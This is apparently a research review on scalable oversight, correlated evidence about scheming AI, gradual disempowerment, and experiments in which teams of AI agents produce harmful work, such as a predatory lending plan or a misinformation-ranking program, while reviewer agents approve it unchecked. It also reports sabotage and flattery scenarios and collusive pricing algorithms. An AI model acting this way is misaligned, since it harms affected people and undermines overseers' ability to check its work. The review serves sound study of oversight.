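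At the scale of a whole society, people disagree even about which changes are bad. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, objects that the paper treats handing decisions to AI as bad in itself, when an aligned AI might make better decisions than people and give them more effective control over what happens to them. An assisted overseer could measure how many decisions people still make, but two readers could draw opposite conclusions from the figure.

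### Records that nobody kept

The agency has a file on everyone who claimed, but none on people who heard about the second letters and never applied. If there are 5,000 of them, the assistants can't find them by searching the files more thoroughly. Someone would have to survey people with long-term illnesses, or compare the claims with doctors' records. Each extra source also reveals more about patients, so the agency would need their consent, a legal right to the data, or a privacy budget that covers the search.

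The files that do exist may contain the mistake. AI caseworkers record why each claim was closed. If they write "withdrawn" whenever a claimant stops responding, the search in step three will find 3,000 withdrawals, and nothing in the tree will indicate that anyone gave up. An assistant that reads these entries relies on another AI system's description of the events, and if both are copies of one model, the assistant may see nothing wrong with that description.

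The agency can still find out by phoning some of the people concerned. Bowkis and colleagues describe a field where researchers have no such direct check, because they can't put a powerful AI system where it could do serious harm to see whether it is safe. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the powerful system's safety. An overseer in that position can have complete records of every test and still have no direct evidence that the system is safe or unsafe.

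Many totals also span several organisations. If ten companies' assistants flood a public consultation, each company has one part of the record and a commercial reason to keep it private. Amplification can divide up a large body of information, but it assumes that someone has already collected that information.

### Readers who trust the machine's answer

Even with complete records, somebody has to judge the questions at the bottom of the tree. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing protocols assume one person can judge each of these clearly and correctly. In research on AI safety, a bottom question might be how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to the next. Experts may disagree about that, as they do about the larger question. Splitting a question still helps if its parts are easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say nobody yet knows how often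 this is true for the problems they care about.

If the readers' judgments are biased, the estimated total will be too. Suppose the agency's readers take a claimant's silence as a sign of recovery, and so wrongly judge that a quarter of the people who qualified did not. They count 180 of the 300 instead of 240, and the estimate for all 3,000 falls from 2,400 to 1,800. Reading every file would remove the sampling error, but the answer would still be 1,800.

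In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people check an AI system that they know is usually right. They gave 106 UK freelancers 48 questions each over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer and explanation from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a new estimate. They gave a final estimate after about 20 minutes of online research without other AI systems.

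Half the participants also received research guidelines that the same model had written for checking that particular answer. The model was right on 75% of the questions. People with the guidelines finished with the right answer 73% of the time, and people without them 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with guidelines did significantly worse in the first of two waves, but not in the second.

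The changes in participants' confidence are more worrying. Participants moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong, so they had some ability to detect its errors. But their confidence in the wrong answer still rose further after they researched it. They often explained that they had found nothing against the model's answer. One wrote, "There [was] no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". The guidelines could have pointed them to such information, but experts who reviewed the 12 questions the model got wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

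Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On the factual questions, participants who got the right answer had sent fewer messages, 4.5 on average against 5.6, and those who sent none did best. This fits a simple strategy of answering when you know and copying the model when you don't. Suppose a person knows 20 answers out of 100 and guesses the rest, scoring 60, while the model scores 75 and is as accurate on the 20 the person knows as on the rest. If the person answers those 20 and copies the model on the other 80, they score 20 + 60 = 80. That beats either score alone, although the person caught no mistakes outside the 20 questions they already knew. If the model also got those 20 right, the strategy would score no higher than the model alone.

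The experiment used non-experts, two-choice questions and fairly simple help, and Recchia and colleagues warn that it provides little evidence about scalable oversight in general. They didn't test multi-round debate. In a smaller preliminary experiment, people who chatted with an older model were right 69% of the time, and people who also read a short argument for each side were right 73% of the time, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found more encouraging results for debate itself. A reader at the agency might therefore do better with an opponent who argues that the silent claimant is still ill than with a list of things to look up.

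The agency could also hide the assistant's view until each reader has written down their own. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this won't always be enough, because judges may guess what a capable system would say and lean towards it. If all 300 readers do that, their judgments will mostly repeat one model's view, and the margin of 130 doesn't allow for that model's mistakes.

### Putting the partial answers back together

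Combining evidence is much harder than adding up claimants, which is simple arithmetic. Bowkis and colleagues illustrate their warning about overconfident safety verdicts with ten research papers by an AI system. Each paper provides evidence that the next system isn't scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden aim), but all ten share an assumption that nobody has noticed, such as a particular theory of how AI agents behave.

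To see how much this can matter, suppose an overseer starts by thinking it equally likely that the new system is safe or dangerous. Each result is three times as likely if the system is safe. If the results are independent, she multiplies these ratios, and ten of them give

3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1 in favour of safety

That leaves a probability of danger of 1/59,050, or about 0.002%. Now suppose all ten results rest on one assumption that still has a 10% chance of being false after she has seen them. If it is false, the results reveal nothing and she is back at 50%. The probability of danger is then

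0.9 × 1/59,050 + 0.1 × 1/2 ≈ 0.05

This is about 5%, roughly 3,000 times as high. The table shows what happens with fewer or more results if the chance that the assumption is false stays at 10%.

| Results favouring safety | Danger if independent | Danger with one shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 5.0% |
| 100 | almost zero | 5.0% |

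After about five results, more results that rest on the same assumption barely reduce the probability of danger. Results that rest on different assumptions help much more. If five of the ten results rest on one assumption and five on another, and the two assumptions fail independently, the probability falls to about 0.6%. The overseer can also test a shared assumption directly. If she can reduce the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the probability of danger falls to 0.5% without an eleventh result.

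An assisted overseer can judge the total only if she knows what the results have in common. Bowkis and colleagues list three possible sources of overlap: the AI systems that produce the research may share training data and weights, the human reviewers may share biases, and the research may share methods and concepts. The overseer could ask her assistants about each of these, and some links would be easy to find, such as two papers that use the same technique. But even a check of every pair can miss other links, because results can be independent in pairs and still depend on one another as a group. For example, suppose you toss two fair coins and record how each one lands and whether they match. Any two of these three facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

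The links can also change suddenly. Many papers might assume that an AI system can't deliberately influence its own training. If a new system learns to do so, those papers all fail at once, even though they had seemed unrelated. Using only a few key papers would make the links easier to follow, but if an AI system picks them, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter.

Bowkis and colleagues think debate and amplification don't solve this, because both rely on the parts being straightforward to recombine. A debate typically breaks a claim into parts that, if true, together imply it. Here the answer for each part is a probability, and the right total depends on how the parts are related. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using the networks safety engineers draw to show which uncertainties depend on which, and testing AI systems on sets of related events with known outcomes. They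 also suggest having AI condense a body of research into a few new results that people can check.

The paper is an argument and reports no experiment in which a protocol failed for this reason, but it is convincing about the kind of total it discusses. The benefits agency is better off when it can count, but many of its questions also need inference. Suppose ten regional offices each report that silent claimants have probably recovered, and all ten rely on the same old survey. The overseer then has only one piece of evidence. She would learn more by phoning 50 silent claimants in one region than from ten more such reports.

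### Assistants that warn people

If the systems were intent-aligned, perhaps nobody would need to ask about the total. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an intent-aligned system is one that tries to do what you want. He has argued that a central example of misalignment is a system that keeps a company's board happy with each decision while moving further from what the board really wants. An aligned AI chief executive would explain to the board where the company was going. Under this definition, the agency's caseworkers should mention the silent claimants without being asked.

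*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* applies the same reasoning to whole societies. The leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies could have truthful assistants, far more capable than any human adviser, that would tell them if their choices were leading to catastrophe. Because there would be so few of them, the leaders could probably agree to change course, and their assistants could help them do it. Carl Shulman makes a similar argument about governments, which already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than the risk of extinction.

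The notes add that gradual problems give people time. A coup might be irreversible by the time anyone noticed it, but people could study a slow loss of influence as it happened and use AI to respond. They could also set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. According to the notes, the most likely outcomes are that this work would succeed or that the systems would sabotage it, which would be a more familiar danger than slow drift. The notes describe a third outcome as less likely but plausible, in which moderately misaligned systems neither help much nor sabotage the work.

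These are good reasons to expect fewer surprises from aligned systems. Still, a system can try to do what you want without knowing how. Intent alignment removes an assistant's reasons to hide a problem, but it doesn't supply missing data or a way to combine evidence. An assistant can't warn the minister about people who never applied if it has no record of them, and one that treats ten linked reports as independent will give her false confidence without meaning to.

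"Aligned" also has different meanings in this argument. If it means that a system completes each task as its developer intended, a caseworker can be aligned without taking the agency's total into account. If it means that the system serves everything its principals care about, including the combined effect of its work and that of others, a composition gap is already a failure of alignment. Großmann uses the narrower meaning when he writes that alignment doesn't compose. He argues that if people need a separate standard for the group, the guarantee for each member hasn't carried over, and the same problem recurs when the group deals with people, institutions and other groups. Christiano and Großmann could therefore agree about what happened at the agency but not about what to call it. They would also disagree about the remedy, because Christiano would improve the individual systems, while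 Großmann wants more resources for institutions that can watch for harm and respond to it.

### People who see the total and carry on

Even if all of this works and the overseer reports that 2,400 eligible people gave up, the minister may do nothing. The minister watches the average decision time, which the drift has improved because closing a silent claimant's file avoids a long wait. A better tree of questions could describe the harm more precisely but would not solve this problem, because the overseer can already see the total.

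Much of the dispute about *Gradual Disempowerment* concerns people who could stop the drift but don't want to. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have long had reason to look after citizens because they need citizens' work, and that this reason weakens if AI does the work instead. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts much of this but doubts that everyone would lose. People would still own the companies and receive the profits, governments could tax any income AI systems received, and people with money would still decide which films and books succeeded. It concludes that the most convincing scenarios depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. Its guess is that all humans losing power despite solving alignment is ten times less likely than either of those outcomes.

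According to the notes, that guess is based on a couple of days' work, and nobody has data to test it. Even if it is right, it isn't much comfort to most people, because a small group with truthful assistants could see exactly what was happening to everyone else and be content with it.

The notes also present a scenario, meant as the strongest case for the other side, in which people stop wanting to know the truth. About 20 companies develop leading AI models, and hundreds more adapt them for customers. Many customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. A few people still buy truthful assistants, but others deny that these are more truthful and ignore careful studies showing that they are. In such a society, an assisted overseer could publish the right answer and still fail to persuade people.

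Overseers may also want to stop, but only if others do too. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, imagines companies whose boards tell their AI chief executives to stop consulting them because meetings slow the company down. Every board would like the others to resume meetings, but none wants to be the only one to do so. Christiano replied that an AI system that serves its board only while the board is checking is badly misaligned. Critch sees alignment as a matter of degree, and thinks boards knowingly accept less of it under pressure.

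How much they trade away depends on what happens to those who fall behind. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income and one reinvests 95%, spending the rest on keeping her company under human control. If everyone earns the same return, then by the time the others are 10,000 times richer, she is about 6,900 times richer. Her share has fallen by less than a third, which supports Christiano's view that such pressure works slowly. But if rivals can destroy any company that is slightly weaker this month, she could lose everything by not reinvesting the extra 4%. The optimistic position is much stronger for ordinary markets with secure property than for war or a race in which the first to finish takes everything.

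Agreements can help where the cost is moderate. Suppose ten contractors run the agency's caseworkers, and phoning silent claimants is expensive. A contractor that secretly stops phoning gains £2 million a year until the others notice. They then stop as well, the public loses trust, and every contractor earns £1 million a year less than before. If the others notice after one year, the cheat loses its whole gain over the next two years, so a contractor that expects to stay in business has good reason to keep phoning. If they notice after three years, the gain is £6 million and takes six years to disappear. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* is right that repeated dealings can support cooperation, but they do so only when the parties can see one another's conduct fairly quickly.

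Großmann wants people to monitor the effects of AI systems after deployment, and wants developers and the affected institutions to be ready to act together when harm appears. He also says whoever deploys an AI system should remain identifiable and answerable for what it does. The agency could do this by naming, before the year begins, the official who must act if more than 1,000 eligible people give up, and by publishing the overseer's figure whether or not the minister likes it. Parliament and the public would then know which official to question if nothing was done.

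## Experiments on organisations made of AI agents

Researchers have started to build small organisations out of AI agents and compare their work with a single agent's. In some of these experiments, a team produced work that one of its members, working alone, would have refused to do or done more safely. The experiments also give some idea of which kinds of review help.

### A consultancy and a software team

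Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main results are for its 2025 model, Claude Opus 4.1. The agents in a team shared one goal, and in the main experiment none were told to misbehave.

Ten of the tasks went to an AI consultancy. A client asks for a business plan, and agents playing managers, specialists and interns email one another in rounds until a communications director writes the proposal. The researchers modelled each request on conduct that a US federal agency had acted against. In one, a bank wants 25% more profit from consumer loans within 18 months, and mentions that poorer households and some minority communities bring in 3.2 times as much revenue per dollar lent because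 they extend their loans and pay late fees. Countrywide Financial paid $335 million in 2011 to settle claims of discriminatory lending. The single agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and had to simulate the team's discussion before writing the proposal.

The other two tasks went to a software team. A project manager split the work into parts and assigned them to coding agents. Each coder wrote its part and then sent it to another coder, who could approve it or reject it with comments. Coders had no other way to communicate. One task was to write a program that recommends 50 news articles from a collection in which fake news tends to attract more views. The other was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. In both tasks,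 no program could fully meet both the business goal and the safety goal.

Seven language models from different companies scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and again for ethics. The ethics score covered eight areas, such as discrimination and personal freedom, taken from the constitution that Anthropic publishes and trains Claude to follow. The researchers scored the software without these judges, by running each program on new data and counting the views and fake articles, or the costs and missed sepsis cases.

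### More effective and less ethical

A single agent asked to help the bank refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed a fairer plan, which scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics. A team of agents proposed looking for customers in areas where households earned less than $45,000, attracting them with financial education events, and keeping records to defend the practice to regulators. Its plan scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

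Across the ten consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics than teams. Refusals explain some of this gap, since they scored 6.86 on average and single agents refused more often. When an agent in a team refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on, so its refusal rarely reached the final proposal. When Shen and colleagues left out all refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, about 78% of the original.

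The language models that graded the proposals might have been rewarding cautious wording. To test this, the researchers had people rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out. The raters didn't know whether a team or a single agent had written each one. They gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the single agents' proposals 0.72. The language models had given the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, a slightly larger gap. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were paid members of the public rather than ethicists.

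The researchers also tried 90 designs for the consultancy, varying the number of agents from 3 to 16, the mix of roles, who could email whom, and whether the team had a hierarchy. These changes made little difference to the gap. The number of agents told to ignore ethics mattered more, and adding even a few of them lowered the ethics score without raising the business score to match. In the software tasks, teams of two, four and eight coders all scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85 for ethics, against about 0.95 for a single agent, so most of the loss came from splitting the work at all rather than from adding more agents.

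### Constraints missing from the sub-task

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why this happened. When a manager split up a task and described each part, the agents tended to drop any constraint that the description left out. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents told to produce a financial projection or search the web did so without raising any. A single agent working alone was given the whole problem and always considered the ethics.

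One run of the news task shows how far this can go. The brief asked for fewer than 5% fake articles among the 50 recommendations. One agent in the team wrote documentation with a target of below 20%. Another wrote the code that ranked the articles, using the formula

priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

and put the highest priorities first. Suppose the system is 0.8 confident about two articles. One that scores 0.9 for misinformation gets a priority of 0.87, while one that scores 0.1 gets 0.31, so the program recommends the fake. In that run, 88% of the recommended articles were fake. A single agent on the same task lowered an article's score when it looked unreliable, and 20% of its recommendations were fake.

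The formula might be reasonable for a different job, such as choosing which articles a fact-checker should read first, so a reviewer who saw only a ticket asking for articles in order of priority could approve it. The failure is a composition gap only if reviewers see only the ticket, because a reviewer who also had the brief should reject the formula.

*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) describes a hypothetical company where a research agent logs a bug fix for a module called Titan, and a marketing agent mentions the fix in an email to customers. If the company hasn't announced Titan yet, the email reveals a secret. The research agent was right to log the fix, and the marketing agent had no way of knowing that the entry was confidential.

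The consultancy's failures differ from both cases because they were visible in a single finished document. The people who rated the 74 proposals read them one at a time and could see what was wrong. The harm didn't show in any one agent's contribution, but a bank manager who read the whole plan could have stopped it. This experiment doesn't test for drift that appears only after thousands of finished plans, which would be harder to catch.

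### Reviewers who approve without looking at the whole

The approval loop should have caught some of these problems. In one run of the news task, a coder came up with a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the coder responsible for the ranking engine to approve it. The second coder had written a more balanced method, but approved the request without mentioning that the two conflicted. More generally, reviewers ran the existing tests and approved the work if the tests passed.

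Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer can make matters worse, because each agent may assume that someone else is looking after ethics. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Suppose a coder working alone tests the finished program 90% of the time, but each of eight coders in a team does so only 10% of the time. If the eight decide independently, the chance that at least one of them tests it is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, which is lower than the lone coder's 90%.

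Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, measured this on the two software tasks. They used a language model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed that it would do harm, and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, single agents caught a larger share of sepsis cases than teams did, by 0.241 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then compared runs that were alike in these three respects:

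| Runs compared | Advantage of a single agent |
|---|---|
| All runs | 0.241 |
| Alike in testing | 0.184 |
| Alike in testing and noticing harm | 0.168 |
| Alike in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it | 0.039 |

The largest drop comes at the last step. This suggests that teams failed more often because nobody fixed a problem someone had noticed than because nobody noticed it. An agent might say that the fault lay outside its assigned part, which is sensible for a coder who shouldn't change other people's files without permission. The figures are somewhat uncertain, because runs in which an agent tried a fix may have differed in other ways, and the model labelling the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. On the news task, the same behaviours clearly explained the gap for only one of the five models.

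The researchers also tried having coders review one another, giving each coder a dedicated reviewer, and sending everything to the project manager. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to test the whole system for safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document before splitting up the work and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any file. On sepsis, this brought teams back to about the level of single agents. On news, it came close to doing so for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams stayed 8 points behind.

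Adding more reviewers with the same narrow assignments helped little, while adding one agent that was responsible for the whole result and could change it helped a lot. That agent's work was closer to auditing the whole result than to checking individual tasks more strictly.

### Results that change with the model

A better model might not have this problem. Shen and colleagues repeated their experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested more closely for safety in agent work. The table shows how using a team instead of one agent changed the ethics score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

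| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

The gap nearly disappeared on consultancy and sepsis. On news, the newer model recommended less misinformation both alone and in a team, but the difference between the two settings stayed the same.

The gap was also large for Claude Sonnet 4, but the researchers found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored low for ethics both alone and in teams, so there was little room for a gap. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, which made its teams less effective than single agents. Since Anthropic's constitution isn't OpenAI's standard, the researchers also graded the GPT models against OpenAI's published principles, and again found differences in only some scenarios. These results show that the gap doesn't hold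 for every model, but they don't show that teams of GPT models are safe.

Shen and colleagues say the ethics score measures whether a proposal follows a company's published specification, which is only a proxy for whether the proposal is ethical. A plan could follow the specification and still harm people in a way the specification's writers hadn't considered. The choice of scenarios also reflects which companies US agencies had the resources and political support to pursue.

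The follow-up by Srinivasan and colleagues tested newer models and suggests that the problem is not going away. On the sepsis task, teams running Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, scored about 59 percentage points below the same model working alone. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A company that tested Mythos Preview only on the news task could easily conclude that its teams were safe.

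The task's design helps explain the 59-point gap. Of 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, and the program should keep the average below $1,000 while catching at least 95% of cases. To catch that many, it must treat at least 27 patients, which brings the average to at least $1,445. To stay within budget, it can treat at most 14, so it must miss at least half the cases. The gap therefore measures which of two incompatible instructions a system sacrifices. Single agents mostly overspent, and teams more often left patients untreated. Real projects also contain such conflicts, but the gap might be much smaller on a task that can be solved.

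All four researchers on the follow-up also worked on the first study, and the follow-up covers only Claude models, so it isn't an independent replication. Opus 4.1's gap on sepsis shrank from about 15 points in the first study to about 5 in the follow-up, which suggests that fairly small changes in the set-up matter.

### A writing team that rejects made-up claims

Dividing up work and information can also make a team more reliable. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) argues that human institutions have never depended on everyone being trustworthy. They separate duties, so that one person prepares the accounts and another audits them. Waites built a writing system on this principle. A Composer drafts a document. A Corroborator, who can see all the sources, checks whether they support the draft's claims. A Critic, who can't see the sources, judges whether the argument makes sense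 on its own. Software enforces the restrictions, so they don't depend on the Critic following instructions.

Across 474 small writing tasks, the Corroborator classed 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. Completed projects took 4.3 rounds of revision on average, and their quality scores rose by 79% between the first version and the last. In one case, the system was asked to write a literature review from raw search records that couldn't support one. It made things up at first, but after five rounds it declined the task and suggested alternatives, although no agent had instructions to do that.

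This evidence is much weaker than it looks. The 52% comes from the Corroborator's own verdicts, so it includes any false alarms and leaves out any fabrications it missed. A rise in quality is also unsurprising among projects that end only when the draft is good enough. Most importantly, there was no comparison with a single agent given the same tasks, the same sources and 4.3 rounds to revise its own work. Waites acknowledges that these are observations and not a controlled experiment, and that every agent used the same family of models. The system also drafted the paper, under close human direction, as disclosed on its first page.

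The two sets of results are still compatible. The Corroborator had a clear question, everything it needed to answer it, and the power to send a draft back. The coders who approved one another's tickets often had no responsibility for the finished program. Separating information seems to help when some agent is still responsible for each important property, and to do harm otherwise.

Waites also checks one document at a time. A good reader with the sources can find an invented claim in a single document. But if all 474 documents relied on the same few sources and ignored the rest, every document could pass both reviews while the collection gave readers a lopsided view.

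### Code that deteriorates as agents extend it

Unlike a consultancy's proposal, which ends the task, a change to a program stays in the program, and later changes build on it. In a small example from *Needle in the Repo* (2026), an agent must extend an addition function, over three steps, to handle more kinds of number. One solution makes a separate copy of the function for each kind. It passes every test because the tests check only the sums, but anyone who later finds a mistake in the function will have to correct it in every copy. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) warns that such copies build up unnoticed in real projects, because reviewers respond neutrally or positively to the AI-written changes that contain them.

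Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, followed this process over longer sequences. They wrote 36 programming problems with 196 stages in total. At each stage, an agent receives new requirements and the code from the previous stage, and never sees the tests. One measure of deterioration, which the researchers call erosion, starts by giving each function in the program a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

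Complexity here counts the independent paths through a function, so each "if" adds to it. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and five with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the others 20 each, so erosion is 200/300, or about 0.67. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded.

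The researchers tested 15 models and compared the results with 473 open-source projects written mainly by people.

| Measure | AI agents | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

In one program written by Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, as the agent added near-identical branches for each new option. Telling agents to avoid such habits made their initial code cleaner, but on average the code then deteriorated about as quickly as it did without the instruction.

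Orlanski and colleagues show that code gets more tangled as agents extend it. This looks very like drift under local approval, but only a small part of their data concerns code that passed all the tests. The best model passed them all at only 14.8% of stages, and no model completed a whole problem.

Two later studies help to separate untidy code from code that is already broken. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents, including ones running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, build 73 software features in stages, then tested each finished feature as a whole. Of the 273 runs that passed the tests for the last stage, 25.3% failed the test of the whole feature. Among runs in which the new work had passed its tests at every stage, only 7.3% failed the equivalent test. Most of the failures therefore came from uncorrected earlier mistakes rather than from a composition gap.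 In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on each later task twice, once on code written by human developers and once on the agent's own earlier code. Across 1,996 pairs of runs, agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code. When the inherited code passed all its earlier tests and the next task still needed doing, their success rate was 2.7 points higher on their own code, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

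This supports task-level verification, at least in the short run. If someone runs all the old tests after every change, and the tests are good, untidy code seems to do little harm to the next change. But each sequence had only three tasks, and half of the developers' own changes were 17 lines or shorter. A tangled program might not become hard to work with until the thirtieth change, and the experiment couldn't detect that.

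### From one team to an economy

The results suggest that an institution that wants to use teams of agents should test the team as well as the model, write its most important limits into every sub-task, and make someone answerable for the finished product. At the benefits agency, the last step would mean giving one caseworker the job of finding out how many eligible people never got paid, and the authority to change how the other caseworkers request letters.

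It's tempting to go further and multiply a team's gap by the number of teams in use. Suppose 100 hospitals install a sepsis program that misses more cases than it should. If each hospital compares its deaths with last year's, the staff may notice within weeks and remove the program. If the hospitals only compare themselves with one another, the extra deaths will look normal, because they all use the same program. The same flaw in one team's work could therefore lead to very different totals, depending on how people outside the team respond. In these experiments nobody outside responds at all. No patient uses the sepsis program, no borrower signs one of the bank's loans, and no rival bank has to decide whether to copy its plan. (Competition between firms can push a total further in the same direction.)

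Most runs are also too short for drift to build up. Each consultancy starts afresh and writes one proposal, so nothing carries over to the next client. The programming experiments let changes accumulate, but only within a single program and over at most ten stages. The teams mainly illustrate one of the four sources of a composition gap, limits that nobody passed on, rather than small biases, thresholds or choices that are too alike.

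The standard of comparison is also hard to apply to an economy. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the target, which makes sense for a program that one agent could write alone. No single agent could run all of a country's banks, so researchers studying an economy would need another standard for judging the combined result.

In a closer test, researchers might have several AI-run lenders serve the same simulated town for ten years, with a reviewer approving every loan, and track how much debt the town's households end up with. The researchers would still have to decide how borrowers and rival lenders behave. The size of any drift would depend partly on those decisions, as with the simulated news readers who changed their interests.

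## How a metric is gamed when no single act is gaming

Outside these experiments, people respond to what AI systems produce. Customers decide whether to buy, voters choose, and governments pay according to a formula. Each response acts as a score, and organisations that score well usually grow.

System-scale metric gaming occurs when a score drifts away from what it was meant to measure, even though every act that contributes to it is defensible. Goodhart's law applies in these cases even if nobody sets out to beat the score.

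The minister in charge of the benefits agency watches the average decision time, which could improve in several ways that don't help claimants. One contractor could cheat by backdating its decisions, which an auditor can find in the files. Or ten contractors could each switch from letters to email, with good reason, because most claimants answer email sooner. But once all ten have switched, nobody writes to claimants who aren't online. The average can also improve through selection, when no contractor changes anything but the fastest ones get more of the work. Neither the switch to email nor the selection leaves a faulty file.

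### Contractors who never change

Suppose the agency's rules allow two practices when a claimant stops replying. Some contractors phone the claimant, and others close the file after two reminders. Each group starts with half of the million claims a year. Closing files keeps decision times short, and the agency rewards short times with more work, so the workload of the contractors that close files grows 2% faster each quarter. After t quarters, the ratio of their workload to that of the contractors that phone is

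1.02ᵗ : 1

Ten years is 40 quarters, and 1.02⁴⁰ is about 2.21. The contractors that close files then handle 2.21/3.21 of the claims, or about 69%.

If contractors that don't phone lose six eligible people in every thousand claims, and those that phone lose two, the average loss rises from 4 to about 4.75 per thousand as the first group's share of claims grows, or 750 more people a year. A reviewer who compared one contractor's files from the first and last years would find the same conduct in both. The quarterly figures wouldn't look alarming either, since that share rises only from 50% to about 50.5% in the first quarter.

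An investigator looking for someone who had started behaving worse would find no one. The cause is the rule that sends more work to fast contractors, and no claimant's file contains that rule. Krueger and colleagues' population-based training had a similar effect, because it copied whichever learners happened to score well. The agency could stop the shift by dividing the work on some other basis. If it did nothing, and the contractors that make phone calls noticed they were losing work and copied their rivals, the shift would speed up.

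### High prices without threats

A seller normally profits by serving buyers well, because a shop that charges too much loses customers to its rivals. If all the rivals charge high prices, profits rise and buyers get nothing in return. Many economists count supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above the competitive level, as collusion only if sellers reward one another for charging high prices and punish anyone who cuts them. On that view, a regulator could keep prices down by banning algorithms that contain threats.

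*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that this would not be enough. In its basic model, two sellers compete for a fixed amount of demand. Suppose they are petrol stations called North and South. Each day, both choose a price from 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. The cheaper station gets every customer, and they split the customers if the prices match. Production costs nothing, and a monopolist would charge 1. If each station chose its best price for a single day, knowing that the other was doing the same, neither would charge more than 2/k, which is 0.02 with 100 possible prices.

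North goes first and installs a no-regret algorithm. Over T days, such an algorithm earns almost as much as the best single price would have earned against the prices South actually charged:

best fixed price's total − North's total ≤ r(T), where r(T)/T shrinks towards zero

South then adopts any pricing policy that earns it at least as much as choosing prices at random.

Random pricing by one seller can keep prices high. Suppose South picks a price between 0 and 1 each day, each equally likely, without looking at North's. If North charges p, South charges more with probability 1 − p, so North earns p(1 − p) on average. That is largest at p = 0.5, and North's algorithm learns to charge about that much, earning about 0.25 a day. South undercuts it on half of the days, at an average price of 0.25, and earns about 0.125 a day. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, nearly 19 times the competitive price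 of 0.02. South can't be threatening North, because its prices don't depend on anything North does.

South can earn more with a better mixture of prices. Suppose it charges more than x with probability c/x, for every x between c and 1. Then every price in that range earns North the same amount, c. South can make the top of the range slightly more attractive, so that North charges nearly 1. If prices could take any value, South would earn c × ln(1/c), which is largest when c is 1/e, or about 0.37. Each station then earns about 0.37, and buyers pay about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' numerical results are close to this, with an average of about 0.73 when there are 100 possible prices.

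They also show that the arrangement can be stable. Suppose North uses a stricter kind of no-regret algorithm, one that would not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another. South can then do almost as well as possible by choosing its prices at random with fixed probabilities. Neither station could gain much by switching to a different algorithm. High prices therefore don't require a threat or a failure to pursue profit.

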